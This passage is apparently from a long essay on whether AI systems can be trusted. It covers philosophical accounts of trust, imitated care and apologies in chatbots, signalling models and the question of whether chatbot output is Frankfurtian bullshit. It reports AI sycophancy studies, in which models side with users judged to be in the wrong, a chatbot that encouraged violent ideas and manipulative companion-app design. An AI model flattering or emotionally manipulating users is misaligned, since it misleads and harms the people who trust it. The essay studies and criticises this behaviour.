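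Kelp and Simion then question whether betrayal by a machine is so strange. They suggest that trust and reliance involve different kinds of expectation. People who rely on something predict that it will happen, whereas people who trust think that it *should* happen. A machine with a function is subject to norms about how it should work, so people can have the second kind of expectation of it. And if machines can't betray anyone, then everyone who claims to trust their car is mistaken, and defenders of good-will accounts of trust must explain why the mistake is so common. Kelp and Simion also think the issue has practical consequences. AI systems diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust.

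The appeal to ordinary speech is fair but weak, since people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably. Hinchman's case of Bob is a problem for the reply about expectations. Bob did what Ann trusted him to do, but he betrayed her because he did it only under compulsion. On the function account, a machine that reliably does what it is for has met all its obligations, so the account can describe a machine that breaks down but not one that does its job and still lets somebody down by not caring.

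### Trust as an attitude of not questioning

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, agrees with Baier that trust is more than reliance, and that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of it. But he thinks people can also trust objects in this sense. Climbers talk of trusting a rope. Earthquake survivors write that the ground betrayed them, although they relied on it just as much afterwards as before. They could no longer walk on it without thinking about it.

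Nguyen proposes that to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its task and to deflect questions about whether it will. Strong enough evidence can still make them question it. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's good will than before, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

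Nguyen explains that people can feel betrayed by objects because they make those objects part of how they think and act. When someone's memory or hand fails, they feel more than disappointment, because a part of them has stopped working with the rest. Phones and search engines can become parts of a person in the same way, but a bookshelf usually doesn't, so its collapse is only annoying. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and he buys whatever is on it, much as he would act on his own memory.

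Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside the kind Baier described, and he doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism. His account is therefore compatible with Ryan's conclusion if "trustworthy" means deserving trust in Baier's sense. Nguyen also explains why people can be badly shaken when a system fails them, even if they never thought it cared.

Nguyen also identifies a danger that the phrase "mere reliance" makes easy to miss. People who let Google Search direct their attention have handed over part of their thinking to a system that its owner can change without telling them. He calls people technologically gullible if they build new tools into their lives too readily. A doctor who sends AI-drafted replies without reading them closely is gullible in this way about the drafting system, whatever the patients believe about it.

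### A separate notion for AI

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defend the phrase as useful because it covers more than performance. Of the seven requirements in the European guidelines, just one, technical robustness and safety, covers accuracy and resistance to attack. The others include privacy, transparency, fairness, human oversight and accountability.

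Their main example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests it can match or outdo doctors, but some of these systems do much worse on dark skin, and it is nearly impossible to reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis. The first fault is weak evidence that trustworthiness requires more than reliability, since software that misses cancers in dark-skinned patients is unreliable for those patients. The second supports their case better, because a hospital might know exactly how often its software was right and still owe patients an account of who decides on their treatment and who is responsible for mistakes.

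Zanotti and colleagues avoid Metzinger's charge by separating trust in AI from trust between people. Someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a coworker holds it depends on the coworker's competence and moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, fairness and transparency take the place of that obligation. In both cases the person is vulnerable, reliability is necessary but not enough, and an ethical element adds assurance. Zanotti and colleagues would not extend this notion of trust to lifts and thermostats, which are more predictable and don't make decisions with such large effects on people's lives.

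They also answer the worry about responsibility. One could instead widen the meaning of "reliable" to include ethical requirements, but they think this would encourage people to treat ethics as a problem for engineers to solve at the design stage.

This definition is workable for regulators, who can write down what they mean by "trustworthy". It is less useful to members of the public, who will probably take the word to mean what it means when they say it of a friend or a doctor. A system could meet all seven requirements and still write "we are thinking of you" to someone when nobody in the office that uses it is thinking of that person.

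### Aiming at reliability

Dorsch and Deroy draw the opposite practical conclusion, that developers should make systems reliable and tell users how reliable they are, without inviting moral trust. They propose that scientists and policymakers speak of trustworthiness only when they mean something more than reliability. If "reliable" would do equally well in a sentence, "trustworthy" falsely suggests something more.

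They test this on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the case over the long term. Above a certain threshold an investigation is mandatory, and below it a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information. Screeners have information that the tool lacks. For instance, parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the tool tends to treat these calls as a sign of a more serious case.

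Dorsch and Deroy argue that moral qualities in the tool would not help the screener decide when to follow the score and when to depart from it. Even a perfectly moral human in the tool's place might misjudge the risk to a child. If the tool had feelings and reported that it gave a score of 15 out of 20 out of fear, the screener would still have to work out why it was afraid. Dorsch and Deroy consider figures showing how often a system is right more useful, and they cite experiments in which such figures improved calibration, the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is.

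This argument is persuasive for the screening tool, but Dorsch and Deroy expressly limit it to systems trained on data with known right answers. A letter of condolence has no right answer to check it against. The limit matters because people fall back on moral trust when they have no evidence about reliability. In Dorsch and Deroy's own example of useful trust, someone lets their partner cut their hair for the first time. They have no earlier haircuts to judge by, so they trust the partner to be careful out of consideration for them. A user who asks a language model for comfort or marriage advice often lacks such evidence too, and no published score would help much.

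The most serious difficulty for this advice is that people may trust conversational systems whatever anyone tells them. Dorsch and Deroy mention the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that people, who grow up depending on one another, may be unable to avoid trusting sufficiently sophisticated machines. Ryan discusses Coeckelbergh's related idea that machines can win a "quasi trust" by appearing to people as social partners, and replies that such trust is misplaced. Ryan may be right, but people don't stop trusting a machine just because their trust is misplaced. Nguyen's novice climbers have the opposite problem. They know that the rope will hold but cannot stop worrying, and they overcome this by falling repeatedly until they are bored, not by learning more about ropes. If beliefs have so little control over trust, a notice that a chatbot has no feelings may not have much effect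 on someone who talks to it every night.

Dorsch and Deroy answer by separating how people do behave towards AI from how they ought to. This protects their claim about what AI deserves but weakens their hope that communicating reliability is enough. It also strengthens their case against adding more features that invite trust, such as emotional cues that make a system seem to care. If users can't easily withhold their trust, more of the duty falls on the people who decide how the system addresses them.

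### The people behind the system

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust somebody else. Ryan thinks this is the only sense in which such trust can be well placed. Buyers on eBay rely on the website and its algorithms to work, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. If an algorithm harms them, the people who failed to put proper safeguards in place have broken that trust. Passengers can also resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee, and Ryan sees no reason to add the airline's software to the things they trust.

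Nguyen doubts that trust in an object is always trust in its maker. A climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, not whether its manufacturer meant well. And the makers of some learning systems don't fully understand how those systems work. Both points show that a maker's good intentions are not enough to make a system reliable, but they don't contradict Ryan's view about where moral trust belongs, because they don't show that the system itself could have good will.

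Song's proposal, as Kelp and Simion report it, combines the two concerns. An AI system is part of a network that also includes people, and Song says we can and should trust the network if the people are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. The objection is good, and it applies to any large hospital, with or without AI. As Bennett noted, people can distrust a bureaucracy while admiring everyone in it.

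A hospital that sends machine-written letters can't excuse a callous one by saying that the software wrote it. The hospital chose the software and put its name to the letter, and it has to keep checking the system because the developer may alter it. At Vanderbilt, a dean apologised for a message written with ChatGPT. But a hospital can still deserve trust while using a system that has no good will, just as it can while using a printer, provided that its staff care about the families they write to and make sure that the letters serve them.

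The family then needs some way to tell whether the staff care. Any hospital can now get warm wording from a language model, so the family may learn more from whether a member of staff answers when they write back than from the wording itself.

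## How imitated sincerity and care win trust

A doctor who writes to a bereaved family usually reports facts, such as that the patient died without pain, and expresses feelings, such as that the staff are sorry. The report is sincere if the doctor believes it, and the condolence is sincere if the doctor feels it. A doctor can easily get every fact right but add the sympathy out of habit. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. The same is true of condolences, so the family can't test the doctor's sympathy by checking facts.

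Care takes longer to show than either kind of sincerity. One doctor may feel real sorrow while writing to a family and forget them by the evening, while another may write stiffly but later ring twice to ask how they are. Baier held that trustworthy people feel some concern for those who trust them, and that this concern is most noticeable when things go wrong. A letter often arrives before the doctor has had a chance to show such concern, so the family has to guess from the words whether the doctor cares.

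### What the word "simulated" assumes

Saying that an AI system simulates sincerity or care assumes that it has no beliefs or feelings of its own. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, makes this assumption openly for emotions. People dispute it, especially for beliefs. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like", but Magnus and colleagues, who quote them, are doubtful. Many users don't share the assumption either. In a study that Masotti cites, 67% of participants thought there was some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious.

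If a model has beliefs, its factual statements can be sincere, and it can also lie. Its condolences would still be empty, because sincere condolences require feeling. If it also has something like concern, its kind words could be sincere too, rather than imitated. People who confide in a chatbot might then be right to count on its good will.

Much of the argument about institutions would still hold. Kind wording would remain poor evidence of concern, because training rewards it whether or not the model is concerned. And a bereaved family could not infer from a model's concern that the hospital's staff care, just as they could not infer it from the concern of a kind copywriter hired to write the hospital's messages.

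### Compassion and guilt

Masotti explains that imitated emotion is so effective because people use displays of emotion to judge whom to trust, which is a good method with other people. He imagines a driver whose car breaks down on a deserted road with no phone signal. One stranger smiles warmly and asks in a worried voice how he can help. Another makes the same offer in a monotone, with a blank face. Most drivers would trust the first stranger more, though they know nothing else about either of them. Compassion includes a motive to relieve suffering, so someone who seems to feel it will probably try harder to help.

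Guilt has a similar role after someone has done wrong. Suppose a woman gossips about a friend and then apologises in a flat voice with a calm face. The friend will doubt her promise not to do it again, because the woman doesn't seem to feel bad. Masotti cites a 2006 study by Hareli and Eisikovits, who found that apologies won more forgiveness when they conveyed guilt. He adds that guilt is evidence only about the particular wrong, so a good apology for gossiping isn't enough reason to trust the woman with the friend's pets.

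Chatbots readily produce both displays. In Masotti's main example, Alan tells a companion program, FriendGPT, about his mental health struggles. The program replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been and promises to be there when he needs it, while its avatar smiles. Alan comes to trust it, as he might reasonably trust a person who wrote the same words. Masotti uses the term Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap for cases where people infer trustworthiness from a display of emotion when nothing connects the two.

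Alan's trust is misplaced even if the program comforts him for years, because its kind words were no evidence that it would keep doing so. The company that owns it could alter it or shut it down next week. Users of Replika, a companion app, reported great distress after its owner removed some features.

To the objection that people fake emotions too, Masotti replies that emotional manipulators are rare enough for trust based on perceived emotion to work. If they were the norm, he argues, nobody would trust on that basis. He is less convincing about how strongly machine-made emotion affects trust, since his main cases are hypothetical. He also notes that researchers have found an exception in which perceived compassion lowers trust.

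Telling people that the emotion isn't real may not help much. Masotti considers an "Authenticity Alert", a regular notice reminding users that their companion has no feelings. He cites work by Nass and Moon against the idea, which found that people were excessively polite when giving computers feedback on their performance, even while denying that computers have feelings. In a 2001 study by Sherry Turkle and her colleagues, the main developer of a robot called Cog spent half an hour showing each of thirty children that it was a long list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Masotti accepts that adults may differ from children, and that alerts could reduce misplaced trust without ending it.

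### Why a chatbot's apology falls short

An apology is a harder case for a machine than a condolence, because a person who apologises also takes responsibility. In October 2024 someone told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that the user's trust was important to it and that it wanted to help make things right (quoted in Magnus et al.).

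Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the fullest kind of apology, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls categorical. Smith lists twelve features of it, including accepting blame, having the standing to do so, acknowledging the harm, feeling sorrow or guilt, promising to reform, and keeping that promise for life despite temptation. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as the recording a bank plays to callers on hold. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can offer at most a rote apology, however well its words fit the occasion.

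Smith's list describes an ideal, so chatbots' failure to meet it doesn't prove that they can't apologise at all. Magnus and colleagues therefore also argue that apologising is something a speaker does with words, as an umpire does when calling a play, and that only a speaker with beliefs about itself can do it. They argue that a model produces the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and that echoing other people's first-person sentences doesn't give the model beliefs about itself.

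They also make a moral argument. When we accept an apology, we treat the other party as accountable and able to commit to doing better. Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis, and a person who did that would just be smoothing things over.

Fintan Mallory thinks people treat chatbots' factual answers as a useful fiction. They pretend that a speaker has asserted something, and so learn about the world, much as stargazers find a star by looking near the belt of Orion, an imaginary hunter. Magnus and colleagues accept this account for factual answers but not for apologies, since someone who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns nothing about the world. They allow that the pretence could become informative if chatbots apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when they had made none.

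The argument from language is the weaker one. If models do have belief-like states, learning the word "I" from other people's writing doesn't rule out beliefs about themselves, since children learn it from others too. The moral argument holds up better because it concerns conduct. Magnus and colleagues complain that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. A memory would fix that, but they point out that a better answer next time wouldn't show that the earlier apology expressed a decision to improve. Only Microsoft could have refunded the $130, and Copilot's reply didn't commit the company to anything. Still, research that Magnus and colleagues carried out with others suggests that people prefer chatbot apologies that include explanations and empathy.

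### Signs that anyone can copy

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described trust as a judgment based on visible signs of hidden qualities such as honesty. People must also judge whether to trust the signs, because an impostor who would gain from being trusted has a reason to copy the signs.

A reader can calculate how strongly a warm message suggests that its sender cares. Suppose that 60 out of 100 senders care about the people they write to, and that 90% of the caring senders and 20% of the uncaring ones write warmly. Then 54 caring senders and eight uncaring ones write warmly, so 54 out of 62 warm messages, or 87%, come from someone who cares. Reading a warm message therefore raises the reader's estimate that the sender cares from 60% to 87%.

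Now suppose uncaring senders get a language model and more of them write warmly. If a share *m* of them do, the chance that the sender of a warm message cares is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4*m*).

| Uncaring senders who write warmly | Chance of care after a warm message | Chance of care after a cold message |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 16% |
| 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, both kinds of sender write warmly equally often, so a warm message does not help the reader work out which kind sent it. The percentages are invented, but the calculation, Bayes' rule, works with any others.

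The consequences depend on whether readers notice the change. Readers who do will discount every warm message, including those from people who care. Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* uses a model in which people trust only if the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. If a patient would lose four times as much from misplaced trust as she would gain from well-placed trust, she should trust a doctor only when the chance that he cares is above 80%. If that chance falls from 87% to 69%, she will stop confiding even in doctors who care and have not changed their behavior.

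The imitation harms sincere senders when readers adjust for it. Readers who don't notice it are harmed instead, because they go on treating warm messages as 87% reliable. They trust the caring doctors as much as before, but they make more mistakes. In the first row of the table, eight of the 62 warm messages come from people who don't care, compared with 36 of 90 in the last row.

In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, a signal separates honest people from cheats if it costs more than a cheat would gain by abusing trust once, but less than an honest person would gain from a long relationship. Their example is a used-car dealer, who can't afford to give a three-year guarantee on cars that he knows are bad. A long personal letter used to come close to meeting this condition, since few people would spend an hour writing to someone they cared nothing about. With a language model, anyone can produce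 such a letter with almost no effort.

Losing a signal doesn't always reduce trust, though. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran a trust game in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, and expected trust to be higher overall when players could send costly signals. It wasn't, and in some conditions it was lower. They think this was because many players who stood to gain by cheating behaved honestly anyway. A laboratory game is very different from a hospital, but the result suggests that people who already have good reason to trust one another may not need signals much.

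Readers can also check whether senders are genuine. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, treats this as a game like poker, in which mimics bluff and readers decide whether to check. His examples include teenagers with fake driving licences and Tutsis who pretended to be Hutus to survive the Rwandan genocide. Checking benefits the reader only if mimics make up a large enough share of the people showing the sign. The threshold is the cost of a check divided by the average loss prevented by checking a mimic. If a check costs $1, a missed mimic costs $10 and checks catch half of all mimics, the threshold is 1 / (10 × 0.5), or 20%.

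Below the threshold nobody checks, so everyone who finds mimicry worth the effort goes undetected, and making mimicry easier just leads to more of it. Most condolence emails probably fall below the threshold, because a reader loses little by believing one insincere email and has no good way to check. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't tell a caring dean who used ChatGPT from an uncaring one.

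Fearon finds that at higher stakes, where the target checks only some people, the share of mimics settles at the threshold, which depends on the target's costs and losses and not on how much the mimics want to pass. So in this range, a tool that makes mimicry easier leads the target to check more often, which burdens genuine people, but it doesn't raise the share of mimics. If checks are too inaccurate to deter mimics, however, mimics will keep trying even when the target checks everybody.

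### Flattery

A system can also seem to be on someone's side by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI systems sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models and tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

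In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

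Participants also trusted the agreeable version more. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the "moral trust" score combined ratings of how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine the system was, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. This is close to trust in Baier's sense, and the score was 9% higher when the system took the participants' side. Participants often described the flattering systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

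The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. The participants all lived in the United States, and each had only one conversation. Most measures were of what people said they would do. The other two experiments used imagined quarrels, and the participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. In their messages, about 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

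One of these two experiments bears on Masotti's claim about emotional displays. Participants read a reply that sounded either like a close friend or like a machine. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends. It had a modest effect on moral trust, and a smaller one when the reply was flattering. People may care more about being told they were right than about being told someone is there for them.

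In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were identical. Participants gave the supposed person about one point more moral trust, but the researchers found no difference between the two groups in how much flattery swayed their judgement.

Training on human ratings probably encourages flattery, since participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues think this training has likely made models more agreeable already. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the flattery, since participants rated themselves 13% more likely to use the agreeable version again. Public criticism can outweigh that reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT agree with users too much, and which a BBC headline called "dangerously" sycophantic.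 The problem was not limited to that update, since Cheng and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

### Who exploits the trust

People can misplace their trust without anyone exploiting it. Exploiting someone's trust means using it for one's own ends, against the interests they have entrusted, in a way that depends on their not realising. A chatbot that comforts a lonely woman may win trust it doesn't deserve. Its owner exploits that trust if they use it to sell her upgrades she doesn't need.

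An example in Baier's Princeton lectures helps to show who is responsible. A psychotherapist tells one patient to fall backwards and another to say "Trust me!" and catch her, but the second patient is too weak to do it. Baier divides the blame using principles from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. The therapist manipulated the patient who fell, took too little care over what she would expect, and failed to protect her from the loss, but never promised her anything. The second patient gave an assurance and didn't keep it, but was only following instructions.

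A chatbot is in the catcher's position, because other people have trained or instructed it to give its assurances. Unless it has intentions of its own, nobody can sensibly blame it for them. The developer that trained it and the hospital or firm that deploys it are in the therapist's position. A developer that deliberately trains a companion chatbot to keep lonely people online is manipulating them. A hospital that installs a warm chatbot without asking what patients will expect from it is careless.

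Baier wondered whether people really accept Scanlon's principles, since advertisers manipulate others without feeling guilty. Viewers know that an advertiser wants their money, but someone confiding in a companion chatbot may think she is simply talking to a friend. If a developer argued that a warm chatbot is no worse than a warm advertisement, this difference would count against the argument.

Erickson (2026), in *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, describes that confusion as a general condition in which users trust a system that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance as possible harms, but the list does not show how common they are. Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends and that the corporations controlling those services will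 exploit the mistake, so he wants governments to regulate the corporations rather than the AI. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps already sell intimacy through emotionally manipulative design, promising a closeness that can never be mutual.

In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) looked for such design in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. In early 2025 Bhat held ten conversations with each, using the same prompts, such as "I'm feeling lonely". She found affirming language, invented personalities, memory presented as a shared history, and text that appeared gradually as if someone were typing. Claude's reply to the prompt about loneliness included "I'm here for you". A Character.AI persona accepted a romantic proposal, and in another conversation on that platform the chatbot warmly encouraged violent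 ideas.

Bhat and Long distinguish emotional plausibility (how understanding a reply seems) from emotional truth (the user's steady awareness that the system feels nothing). They call emotional plausibility without emotional truth "affective misinformation". Their audit shows that the design features were widespread, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how the features affect users. The audit is also based on one researcher's reading of 60 conversations.

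Language models produce text piece by piece, so the typing effect may partly just show the words as they arrive. Bhat and Long, however, treat it as a pretence of thought because they hold that the whole reply exists almost at once. An invented personality that agrees to a romance is more suspicious, because it has no such technical explanation.

Bhat and Long recommend giving assistants plain titles instead of names, letting users turn off the typing effect, and adding notes to emotional replies explaining that the assistant doesn't feel the emotions it expresses. Masotti's doubts about alerts apply to these notes too. Removing the cues avoids that problem because users then have less to resist. Masotti concludes that developers must either make their systems trustworthy or stop them from eliciting trust.

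### What developers say about care

Developers now use the language of care to describe their own aims. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and named care as one of five values. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, the company says in the constitution that it wants Claude to have good values, show genuine care and attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity.

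Emmer De Albuquerque Green works at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and her two co-authors lead caregiving organisations. They worry about "care-washing", in which caring words make a product seem ethical while it benefits the company and harms its users. They point out that caring for someone often means discouraging them from using a system, but the company would then lose that person's time and data. They also fear that people who accept care from machines will expect less of care in general, and that governments will then spend less on human caregivers. Many caregivers are women whose work has long been undervalued, and the companies use the moral authority of that work to make their products seem ethical.

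The critics don't give an example of OpenAI or Anthropic breaking one of these stated aims, and publishing an aim gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The worry about lower expectations is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on bad faith. Even a developer that is sincere about its aims could help people get used to care that no one feels, and Baier admits that her test would miss a practice people had stopped resenting.

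Nobody can yet verify whether Anthropic has made Claude care about anyone, but conduct is easier to check. Outsiders can test whether a model will tell a user that he was wrong to shout at his sister, and whether it directs someone in a crisis to a person who can help. They can also watch what its developer does when users prefer a model that flatters them.

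## Whether machine output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

In *On bullshit*, first published in 1986, Frankfurt (1988) calls talk bullshit when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, and he distinguishes it from lying. Critics of chatbots took up the term soon after ChatGPT appeared. If it fits, a hospital that lets a language model write its letters may be sending out statements that nobody has tried to make true. The term less obviously fits a sentence such as "I am so sorry", which isn't mainly a statement of fact.

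### Liars and bullshitters

On Frankfurt's account, a liar has to pay attention to the truth. Someone who lies about having twenty dollars in his pocket must think he knows what is in the pocket, and he chooses his falsehood with that in mind. He hides from his listener that he is trying to make her believe something he thinks is false.

Frankfurt imagines a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to see him as a patriot. He isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history, but he conceals that he doesn't particularly care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt concludes that bullshitters may not deceive anyone about the facts, but they always misrepresent what they are up to.

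Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which is fake because of how it was made, even if it is an exact copy. He nevertheless wrote that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". Liars keep track of the facts to steer people away from them, while people who say whatever suits them can lose the habit of checking what is true.

One of Frankfurt's own cases doesn't fit this account well. In the 1930s Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She recalled that he was disgusted and told her she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that she wasn't even trying to describe her feeling accurately. But Pascal was hardly concealing a purpose. Her case suggests that a lack of concern for truth is enough for bullshit, without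 the pretence that the orator's case seems to require.

### Soft and hard bullshit

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, turned this ambiguity into a distinction. A Language Log post of the same name drew attention to it in June 2024. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. Pascal's remark would be soft and the orator's speech hard.

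Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they presumably match its design, which is to continue a text as a person plausibly might, so it aims to be convincing rather than accurate. Many plausible sentences are true, so ChatGPT will often be right, just as a good human bullshitter often is.

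The three philosophers are more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to sound like an ordinary partner in conversation. If a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT is trying to pass itself off as a speaker with beliefs and aims. They admit that this step depends on disputed views about the mind. The intentions of people who use the program raise no such difficulty. For example, a student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it.

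The paper also aims to replace the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements. People who hallucinate seem to perceive something that isn't there, so the word suggests that the chatbot normally perceives the world correctly and occasionally misperceives it. Hicks and his colleagues argue that the model does the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

### Indifference without a mind

The most common objection to calling machine output bullshit is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature website, calls the charge a category mistake. A language model has no beliefs or desires, so calling it indifferent to truth is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

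Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipated this objection. They admit that a rock can't care about truth either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. But ChatGPT, they reply, produces sentences that look like assertions. This is a fair reply, but it changes the complaint. The problem is now that the output looks like the word of someone who cares about truth when nothing behind it does.

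Somebody usually arranges for it to look that way. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, suggested the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". He didn't spell out what he meant, but the natural reading is that the intentions belong to the people at the company that offers the program as a source of answers, or in the office that puts its name to the text. On this reading, Frankfurt's full account applies, including the pretence, without anyone having to decide whether a model has a mind.

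The Springer Nature essay also needs something like this reading. It claims that systems that imitate scientific or legal authority without any grounding deserve the name "bullshit machines" more than ChatGPT does. But those systems have no more beliefs or desires than ChatGPT has, so if the category mistake rules out the charge against ChatGPT, it also rules out the charge against them.

### Models trained to be accurate

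Another objection is that the label "bullshit" misdescribes the technology. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* argues that two academic critics of AI, Flenady and Sparrow, confuse human intent with the "statistical, accuracy-driven nature of generative AI" when they use Frankfurt.

Hicks and his colleagues based their case on the fact that language models are designed to predict text. Harvard Gazette's *If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring* reports that at a 2026 panel discussion, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain said chatbots had become far more accurate since 2022, especially in medical diagnosis. But Frankfurt allowed that bullshit can be true, so it also matters why the statements are accurate. A thermometer's reading changes when the temperature does. If training makes a model's statements depend on the facts in a similar way, they lack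 the fault Frankfurt complained of, even if the model doesn't care about truth. They have that fault if training rewards answers that please people whether or not they are true. The answer may therefore differ between models, and between subjects for the same model, so an argument about how all language models work can't settle it.

### The word in the classroom

Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology. He also said that low marks had become much more common among students in their first two years, which he attributed mainly to AI. One lecturer's impression of his marks is weak evidence that AI lowered them, and it is no evidence that calling AI output bullshit would discourage students from using it.

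Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the word "bullshit" does harm. He thinks Frankfurt's concept has implausible implications when applied to ChatGPT, and that earlier critics did not fully address the argument of Hicks and his colleagues on its own terms. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, arguing that it conflicts with the current consensus on good teaching and undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI does there. In a shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he asks for memorable concepts that pick out particular kinds of bad output or use, "not blanket moral judgements".

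The request is reasonable, because a student who learns that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit has not learned which of its answers to check. A hospital manager likewise needs to know whether a drafting system invents appointment times or overstates what a treatment can do. However, Routledge's complaint about the word's effects in teaching doesn't show that the description is false, since a description can be both true and unhelpful.

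### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to address the dispute with a measurement. They treat the probability a model assigns to a statement when asked directly as its belief, without settling whether models really have beliefs, and compare it with the model's statements to users. If the model is indifferent to truth, the two should be only weakly related.

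Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. Beliefs run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and a claim counts as 1 if the model says "true" and 0 if it says "false". The correlation is

r = (average belief when it says "true" − average belief when it says "false") ÷ (standard deviation of the beliefs) × √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of "true" claims. Take four statements in which the speaker's beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and three possible speakers.

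| Statement | Belief | Honest speaker | Erratic speaker | Consistent liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | true | false |
| B | 0.8 | true | false | false |
| C | 0.2 | false | false | true |
| D | 0.1 | false | true | true |
| **Index** | | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The honest speaker says "true" of statements with an average belief of 0.85 and "false" of statements with an average of 0.15. The difference is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.354, and the square root is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.99 and an index of about 0.01. The liar's correlation is −0.99, but the index ignores the sign, so the liar also scores about 0.01. This matches Frankfurt's view that a liar's words depend on the truth as closely as an honest person's do. For the erratic speaker, both averages are 0.5, so the correlation is zero and the index is 1.

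The index is undefined in a case where one would most want a result. A salesman who says "true" to everything because that is what sells is a textbook bullshitter, but since he never says "false", there is no second average to subtract.

The index also scores selective lying as indifference. The erratic speaker in the table could be someone who follows the truth closely, tells it about A and C, and lies about B and D because those lies are useful. Frankfurt would call this person a liar, but the index gives them the highest possible score for bullshit. In such a small set, a single lie also changes the score a lot. A speaker who is honest about A, B and D but says that C is true scores 0.35.

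### What training for satisfaction did

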